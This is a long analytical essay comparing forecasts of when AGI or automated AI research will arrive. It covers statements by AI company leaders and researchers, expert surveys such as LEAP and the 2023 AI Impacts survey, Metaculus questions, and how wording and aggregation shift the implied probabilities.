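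Amodei's 2026 figures are inconsistent with his 2025 statement if "almost certainly" meant 95%. A 95% probability by the end of 2030 implies at least 95% by early 2036, but he gave 90%. Either he had become less sure, or "almost certainly" meant a lower probability. The 2026 figures are better to quote because he was answering a direct question about likelihood. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace of progress a warning sign and said "we need to slow down". If the industry did slow down, the dates he gave earlier would need revising.

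At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities people have would exist by the end of the decade. The World Economic Forum's podcast used a different definition of AGI, "smarter than humans at just about everything". Hassabis thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, and that coming up with the right scientific question was much harder. In June he predicted AGI in about 2030, give or take a year.

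"Give or take a year" could imply different probabilities. If Hassabis gives 80% to the years 2029 to 2031 and splits the rest evenly between earlier and later years, he thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2031. If he gives those years only 50%, the figures are 25% and 75%.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail. A company can sensibly aim for a date that it has only a 20% chance of meeting, so these goals are very weak evidence of how likely Altman thinks OpenAI is to meet them.

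Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the clearest numbers of any company leader. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), a May 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, he put the chance that a frontier model can train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He didn't expect this in 2026, and gave 30% for 2027 in reply to an imagined reader who pressed him. He isn't quite consistent about the 2028 figure, which he gives as a lower bound ("60%+") at the start of the essay and as a best guess ("~60%") at the end.

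His numbers also imply that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has a 43% chance of happening in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way around.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it again. Models have improved quickly at the parts he could find measurements for:

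- On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- On making a small training program run faster, Anthropic's models went from an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- On fine-tuning small models, the best AI systems scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions made by human teams.

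He stopped at 30% for 2027 because he thought research also needs some creativity, which AI hadn't yet shown in a major way. The essay came out before most of the year's mathematical results, so he has less reason for that caution now, unless creativity in mathematics doesn't carry over to AI research.

### Researchers outside the companies

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, from the second half of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put his median for full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031. His median was about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes.

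Subtracting one date from the other gives two or three years. But Greenblatt said that once he sees full automation he will expect the later milestone probably within a year. He noted in passing that the difference between the medians is larger than the median difference, and didn't explain. Five invented futures, all equally likely, show how this can happen:

| Future | Full automation of AI research | Gap | AI beats all humans on the job |
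|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 4 years | 2033 |
| C | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 |
| D | 2036 | 1 year | 2037 |
| E | 2045 | 1 year | 2046 |
| **Median** | **2031** | **1 year** | **2033** |

In future B, research is automated early but progress then stalls, so B falls behind future C and becomes the median in the last column. The medians are two years apart, although the typical gap is one year and the average gap is 1.6. The difference between two published medians is therefore not a forecast of the time between the events.

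It is better to forecast the gap between two milestones directly, as Scott Alexander did in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). His milestones were AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outthinks the best human minds in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that the gap would be under one year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten.

Greenblatt expects AI research to be automated early because companies can train models on small versions of it that can be checked automatically, and because improvements in machine learning tend to add up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that by March 2026 he had seen AI complete easily checked software projects that would take people months or years. Patel objected that AI hadn't invented a new theory comparable to group theory, and asked why so many researchers had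 taken so long to get AI to reason if cleverness was what they lacked. Greenblatt blamed the delay on bugs, small details and a shortage of computing power, and thought machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He granted that current models match only mediocre researchers, who aren't much help.

In March 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. He presumably meant that AI had advanced faster than in about nine tenths of the futures he imagined then. He added that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Rob Wiblin quotes the statement in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

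Christiano's March 2026 statement looks one to four years ahead, which is almost exactly 2027 to 2030, but it doesn't amount to a forecast for those years, because a 10% chance and a 60% chance could both be consistent with existing trends. He no longer saw strong quantitative signs that transformative AI wasn't coming soon, which removes one reason for a low upper bound but doesn't set a lower bound. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. His estimates have probably risen since then, but the March statement doesn't show by how much.

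In April 2025 Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, gave a much later median of about 2045 for AI that can fully replace remote workers. He thought that each major new ability had required an enormous increase in computing power, that several were still missing, and that computing power couldn't keep growing so fast for long. He also expected automated researchers to spend much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments. He gave this estimate more than a year and a half ago, before coding agents became widely useful. His argument about experiments has held up better than his date. In July 2026 Wiblin still thought that Anthropic might replace all its staff with AI and find that research only doubled in speed.

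In his predictions for 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said flatly that AGI would not come in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that scaling had reached diminishing returns and that agents had turned out to be unreliable. His claim about agents has held up poorly. Wiblin recounts that in December 2025 programmers found they could leave whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The best explanation he has heard is more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Marcus could still be right about 2027. An AI manager running a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

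Marcus has also bet on the question. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten hard tasks, including writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the probability of AI succeeding is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000), and Marcus only if it is below that. Taken at face value, the bet implies that Brundage's estimate was above 91%, but only that Marcus's was below it. Brundage may, however, have accepted poor odds to get a sceptic to bet at all.

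### "Shocked", "imaginable" and "plausible"

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives his forecast for fully automated AI research in words. In January 2026 he would have been "pretty shocked" to see it in 2027. He found 2028 "imaginable", and 2029 or 2030 was beginning to feel "plausible". In July he moved every category forward by one notch. The last two columns below are two invented readers' guesses at what he means:

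| His word | Year, in January | Year, in July | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shocked" | 2027 | 2026 | 2% | 10% |
| "Imaginable" | 2028 | 2027 | 10% | 30% |
| "Plausible" | 2029–2030 | 2028 | 30% | 60% |

Both readings are plausible, but Reader 1 would put Wiblin's estimate for the end of 2028 at 30%, while Reader 2 would put it at 60%, the same as Clark's.

US intelligence analysts had this problem in 1951, when Sherman Kent's office wrote in an estimate that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

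Wiblin's words do establish an order, and they show that he moved his estimate by what he put at about one year. Useful agents had come about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had surged, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, and letting models think for longer had proved cheaper than he feared. Against that, AI was still bad at messy real-world work. He made 2028 conditional on current trends continuing for another two years, and he still saw "a very real chance" of a slower path into the mid-2030s, which both readers could also accommodate.

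*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, quotes David Patterson saying that there was "zero chance we won't reach AGI by the end of next year". By AGI he meant AI capable of doing all jobs. His statement converts easily to a probability of 100% for the end of 2026. That forecast is about to fail, and a failed forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Patterson presumably meant "very likely", which would have received a much smaller penalty.

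### "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich's prediction, which reads in full "AGI 2027," seems firmer than any of Wiblin's words, but it is harder to grade because it sets no threshold for what counts as AGI. It is the last of nine current forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Benaich's team has published predictions since 2018 and graded them publicly a year later. According to State of AI Report (2026), every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Another forecast on the list, which comes close to automated research, is that an autonomous AI team setting its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. People could argue about the details of such a contest, but they would know what to look for.

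The prediction has no threshold, and even its deadline is unclear. The team normally publishes in autumn, so it may have to decide whether AGI came in 2027 with weeks of the year left. The glossary in the previous edition, *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), doesn't help much. It notes that AGI has no agreed definition and uses the term for machines that could match humans. When Benaich made the prediction, it had already come true by Greg Brockman's standard but not by Shane Legg's.

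The evidence Benaich (2026) cites in his launch essay for *The State of AI Report 2026* leaves room for doubt. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, while people set the tasks and supervised. Benaich adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

The team's grades for its ten 2025 predictions suggest how it may grade "AGI 2027" next autumn. It awarded two hits, five partials and three misses. One hit was for predicting that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, which happened when Kimi K3 led a web development ranking. A prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish got a partial, because several groups had reported discoveries but there was no broad agreement that they were significant.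 "AGI 2027" could easily get a partial too. Lee says the team grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not on the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to grade.

Over eight years the team has scored 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half. That rate can't be used as the probability of AGI in 2027, because the list mixes very different events, from corporate acquisitions to court rulings. The predictions also carry no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether Benaich thought a given one was 90% likely or just worth a try.

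### The statements side by side

The last two columns give each statement's implied probability of AGI by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2030. Where someone gave only a median, these probabilities are bounds.

| Who | When | Milestone | Form | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, 50/50 hunch for one to three | No number | About 50% or more |
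| Hassabis | June 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | About 2030, give or take a year | Low | About 50% or more |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Company goal for March 2028 | No number | No number |
| Clark | May 2026 | Frontier model trains its successor | Probabilities | 30% | At least 60% |
| Greenblatt | Second half of 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median 2030–2031 | Under 50% | Near 50% |
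| Greenblatt | Second half of 2026 | AI beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Christiano | March 2026 | Transformative AI | One to four years is "consistent with" trends | No number | No number |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI fully replaces remote workers | Median about 2045 | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Marcus | Predictions for 2026 | AGI | Flat no for 2026 and 2027 | "No" | No number |
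| Wiblin | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Words | "Imaginable" | At least "plausible" |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | Two words | "Yes" | "Yes" |

### Incentives and inside knowledge

People often dismiss the company leaders' forecasts because the leaders benefit financially when others believe AGI is close. Amodei and Altman need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, and an investor who thinks AGI is close will pay more. Benaich invests in AI companies.

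People at AI companies have an incentive to predict AGI soon, but there is decent evidence that this doesn't fully explain their forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects predict automated AI research sooner than it does, both in private and in public. It gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expect it later. That seems about right. Saying the same thing in private is evidence of sincerity, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

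The leaders' forecasts over the past 18 months have also been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd found them a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "one to two years", powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032. But the rule is based on short forecasts about more modest milestones, so it may not hold for this one.

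In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He could see the change coming because it reached his own company early, but for the same reason he may have overestimated how quickly it would reach other companies. He also complained that people had misunderstood him, since AI can write 90% of the lines without anyone needing 90% fewer engineers.

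Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was so close. According to notes on the interview, also called *We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, Amodei answered that a company can be right about where AI is heading and still go bankrupt by buying a year too early. Anthropic's caution suggests that he is too unsure of the year to risk the company on it, but it doesn't show that he is insincere.

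Insiders have seen unreleased models and may know things that would settle some of the argument. Wiblin thinks one of the biggest open questions is how much training on checkable tasks like coding improves AI at everything else. He says the labs might have the answer from their own experiments but haven't published it. Clark's forecast is unusual because he says he based it mainly on public information, so outsiders can examine most of his evidence and dispute it.

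Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. By his own scoring, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. One of the 17 was that AGI would not arrive that year, which almost everyone would have got right. Benaich's team writes in State of AI Report that it avoids safe predictions because "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". Incentives don't explain Erdil's scepticism as easily. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI and aims to automate the whole economy, so he would seem to have a strong commercial reason to say that AGI is near.

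## Surveys and panels of experts

Company leaders' forecasts are hard to compare because each leader chooses their own milestones and wording. In a survey, many people answer the same question, but small changes in that question can move the answer by years or decades, and the result also depends heavily on who is asked.

The best current source of this kind is LEAP, a standing panel to which the Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions every month. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. More than half of the experts in that wave were therefore economists or think-tank staff. That may not be a weakness, since LEAP defines AGI in terms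 of outperforming professionals in every office occupation at an acceptable price.

The experts on the panel disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 could come from a panel in which everyone is unsure, or from one split between people confident of 2035 and people confident of 2065.

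### From 2050 back to 2030

LEAP asked its two-part question about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The dates from the second part assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough probabilities without that assumption:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
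|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047, so their figure is about 40% by 2047.

The multiplication would be exact for one person, but a group's median answers to the two parts may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if so | By 2039 overall |
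|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **25%** | **12.5%** |

Multiplying the medians gives 20%, but the median of the panelists' overall probabilities is 12.5%. If A and C swapped their answers in the middle column, both medians would stay the same, but the median overall probability would rise to about 24%. The error is probably smaller in practice, because people who are confident that AGI will come also tend to expect it sooner. If the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would give the correct overall median.

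The earliest year in the Institute's summary is 2039, so for 2030 it gives only an upper bound of roughly 20%. Spreading that 20% evenly from the survey to the end of 2039 would put about 7% before the end of 2030. But no panelist was asked about an even spread, so the 7% is not LEAP's forecast.

The panel is also the judge of whether AGI has arrived, and it could be slow to agree. Company leaders have already disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra meets a single written definition. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 could reasonably expect most of the panel to accept it only in 2031. (The panel could also agree too soon.)

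Governments might add a further delay by restricting releases, because LEAP counts only systems that are on sale. In the ninth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also defines the milestone in two different ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard, but a footnote sets a higher one, describing a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main text is safer to quote because it sets out the full criteria.

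Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 20 years before the LEAP experts' median, even though the milestone sounds harder. People who volunteer for a survey about AI progress probably follow the subject closely and may expect more from AI than most people do, but the participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

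The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. Because the respondents' expertise is in security, their answers are better evidence of what policymakers are preparing for than of when AI will reach a technical milestone.

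### What the "23% chance" measured

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, seemed to offer a more direct figure for 2030. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

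But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, whose very small probabilities were discussed earlier, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of panelists is not a probability. She compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all will agree about whether it has. She argued that a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

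This assumes that forecasters give the share they think most likely. But LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average share they expect, so the first volcanologist should answer 51%, which is also her probability of an eruption. The Institute's original reading is therefore correct if panelists understand the scoring and expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

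Nobody should expect that of a panel judging AI progress. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what happens when the panel is fallible. Say an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to pick it even if it isn't. The average share she expects is

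0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

so she should answer 36%, well above her own probability. The same sum can be run backwards to find what an answer of 23% implies:

| What she expects of the panel | Share picking "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share picking "rapid" if it isn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgment | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Occasional mistakes | 90% | 10% | 16% |
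| A lean towards "rapid" | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| A lean away from "rapid" | 70% | 5% | 28% |

Few panelists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted that he had misread it. The answers don't show whether most panelists made the same mistake and gave their own probability of rapid progress. If they did, 23% would mean roughly what the Institute first said it meant.

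The Institute corrected the wording in its paper and forum post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and then nobody could score a direct question or reward the most accurate forecasters. Ezra Karger, who helped write the report, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' answers at least separates his views from theirs.

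titotal replied that a single question can't do this. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will pick "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panel's answers will be random. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for their own probability and adding a second question about the panel that can be scored. This seems clearly better, and it would cost only a little more of the panelists' time. Karger also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence behind it, and titotal agreed that one faulty question didn't invalidate the rest.

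Bouchard separately objected that the slow scenario assumed far too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. She put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at significantly less than 0.1%. She worried that, without a slower option, the scenarios would bias panelists' answers upwards.

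A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" allowed panelists to choose the slow scenario if they expected even less progress, and that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer. The co-author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Since then, AI models have become able to finish many software tasks that take people a day or more, so Bouchard's doubts about that part of the scenario now seem mistaken. But she could still be right about the effect on panelists in 2025. To find out, the Institute would have had to give some of them a version with a slower option.

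In the ninth wave, panelists had to suppose that a scenario had come true, and did not have to guess how the panel would vote. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. To turn these into an overall risk, a reader also needs the probability of each scenario, and the 23% can't safely be used for that.

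### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can fix a probability and ask for the year ("By when is there a 10% chance?"), or fix a year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by 2027?"). Anyone with a settled probability distribution over dates would give consistent answers to both. The first part of LEAP's AGI question fixed the year at 2100, and the second part fixed the probabilities.

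In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the year by which a given probability would be reached, and others for the probability by a given year. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers physical as well as cognitive tasks, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

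People asked for the probability of AGI by a given year tended to imply later dates than people asked for the year when the probability would reach a given level. A researcher who is asked when the chance will reach 10% may assume that it will, and look for a plausible early date. If she is asked about 2027 instead, she may first think that 2027 is very soon, and say 2%.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is a large shift, because the survey's 10% and 50% years are only 20 years apart. If the true 10% year were 2037 instead of 2027, HLMI by 2030 would look like a remote possibility.

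The survey doesn't give a figure for 2030. Linear interpolation between 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 gives 16% for 2030, which is a reasonable rough estimate but has all the same uncertainty about framing as the survey's own figures.

The median forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor are 69 years apart, but the gap is much smaller at near dates. The forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Much of the gap between the medians therefore comes from the distant part of the forecasts, where a modest difference in probability can move the median by decades.

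The 2023 survey's figures are out of date. The survey came before AI agents were useful for much, and its median forecast for HLMI was already 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. Yet in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey.

### The 1% from 2022

A much lower number comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, gives these medians:

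| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 1% is a best guess at the probability of an event by a set date, so it avoids most of the problems with bounds. But the event is a public statement by Bostrom, so a forecaster who thought AGI by 2030 was 3% likely might still have answered 1% if she expected him to take a while to be convinced. The 9% is the median of five people's answers, and one of them changing their mind could have moved it substantially.

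A second question used written tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and experts gave 2046. Superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035, which fits well with about 1% by 2030, and experts gave a 5% chance by 2029.

After the tournament, the Institute sent participants a follow-up survey without rewards for accuracy. It asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world economic output in some year being more than 15% above its previous record. It also asked how likely that same growth was by 2100, without calling it transformative AI:

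| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the same event has 30 more years to happen. But it was lower in all three groups, even among people chosen for their forecasting records. The label "transformative AI" may have made people think about AI breakthroughs, while the plain question made them think about economic history, in which growth that fast has never happened worldwide.

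Very small probabilities may depend even more on how they are elicited. Bouchard cites another Institute survey, published in 2023, in which people asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author who answered her thought this gap reflected a particular difficulty with measuring low probabilities and was weak evidence about the effect of wording on ordinary questions. If so, the tournament's 1% still calls for caution, and 1 in 10,000 calls for much more.

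Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so anyone who quotes the superforecasters' 1% today should give that date. Superforecasters' general reputation is also a poor reason to prefer their 1% to the experts' 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had. By LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters' median year had become slightly earlier than the experts', at 2047 against 2050.

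### When researchers answer in words

In March 2025 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics often cite this as evidence that most researchers think AGI is far off.

It can't support that conclusion, because the question was about one route to AGI and set no deadline. Two invented researchers could both belong to the 76%:

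| Researcher | Her answer | Scaling yields AGI by 2030 | Another route does so by 2030 | AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Very unlikely" | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | "Unlikely" | 25% | 20% | 40% |

(The last column treats the two routes as independent.) Researcher 2 doubts that scaling will be enough but still puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at nearly 50%. If "unlikely" means anything below 50%, her answer sets an upper bound of 50% on the probability that scaling yields AGI by 2030. It sets no bound for other routes and doesn't include her best guess for either route.

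"Current approaches" is vague too. In early 2025 companies had only recently begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Some respondents might have counted this as a current approach, and others as a new idea that went beyond scaling. If AGI arrives in 2029 through a mixture of larger models and new training methods, both the 76% and their critics will be able to claim they were right.

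The largest recent surveys of researchers have focused on what they want and fear. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether public debate and company priorities reflect researchers' attitudes. They believe it is the largest such survey so far. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

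Support for slowing AI down isn't a forecast that AGI is near. A researcher who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance may support a slowdown because she thinks the consequences would be terrible, while a colleague who gives it 50% may oppose a slowdown because he expects great benefits. But if governments or companies did slow AI down, every forecast that assumes they won't would be affected.

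## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting sites and prediction markets offer the most recent group forecasts for 2027 to 2030, because people can update their forecasts at any time, while a survey starts going out of date when it closes. But the events being forecast can be odd. One question depends on a robot building a model Ferrari, and several markets pay out if a company merely announces that it has AGI.

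### How Metaculus turns 1,900 forecasts into one

On Metaculus questions that ask for a date, each user draws a curve that spreads their probability over the years. The site averages the users' latest curves, giving newer ones more weight. The combined probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is therefore a weighted average of the users' probabilities.

If three users give 10%, 40% and 70%, the plain average is 40%. A weighted average might count the newest forecast three times as much as the oldest, and the second-newest twice as much. The result is then 50% if the 70% forecast is the newest and the 10% forecast the oldest, and 30% if the order is reversed. The same three forecasts can therefore give results 20 points apart, depending on the order in which the users updated.

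The site's actual weights favor recent forecasts much more strongly. Its published rule gives the nth-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half the total weight, and the newest 200 have about nine tenths. 80,000 Hours suspects that these questions attract people who are unusually interested in AI, and those who update often are probably even more interested.

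Metaculus' medians for its two AGI questions have moved a lot. The earliest figures below come from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The ranges cover the middle half of each forecast.

| When | Weak AGI | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (weak), early 2025 (main) | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
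| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the main Metaculus question gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, with both dates two years later than they had been a year earlier. Most of the forecasters followed by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also moved their estimates later during 2025, but everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. By July, the median on the main Metaculus question was back within seven months of its early 2025 date. Metaculus figures are therefore hard to compare unless the month is given.

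For the main question, the July figures imply a probability of somewhat under 25% by the end of 2027 and a little over 50% by the end of 2030. For weak AGI, they imply a little over 50% by the end of 2027 and more than 75% by the end of 2030. The late-2024 median for weak AGI was 11 December 2026, which is six days away.

### Model cars and old exams

Anthony (2020) posed the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a few months before GPT-3 came out, and its tests are dated. The main question is newer and harder, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, stores a copy of its text.

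| Condition | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the Loebner Prize type | Weak | The contest no longer runs, so Metaculus has to interpret its rules |
| Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns only make sense with everyday knowledge | Weak | Too easy |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the exam (a score of 600 in 2016) | Weak | Too easy |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Weak | AI companies have little reason to try |
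| Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges | Main | Rewards imitation |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from its instructions | Main | Too hard, if the interest is in office work or research |
| Average 90% on a set of exams in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Main | Too easy |
| Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Main | Probably too easy by now |

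The Turing tests are awkward because an AI can fail them by being too good. A system that answers every question in history, law and chemistry within seconds is clearly not a person, so a company would have to train it to hide what it can do before it could pass. An AI could also replace half the staff of an office and still be identified as a machine in the second hour of an interrogation.

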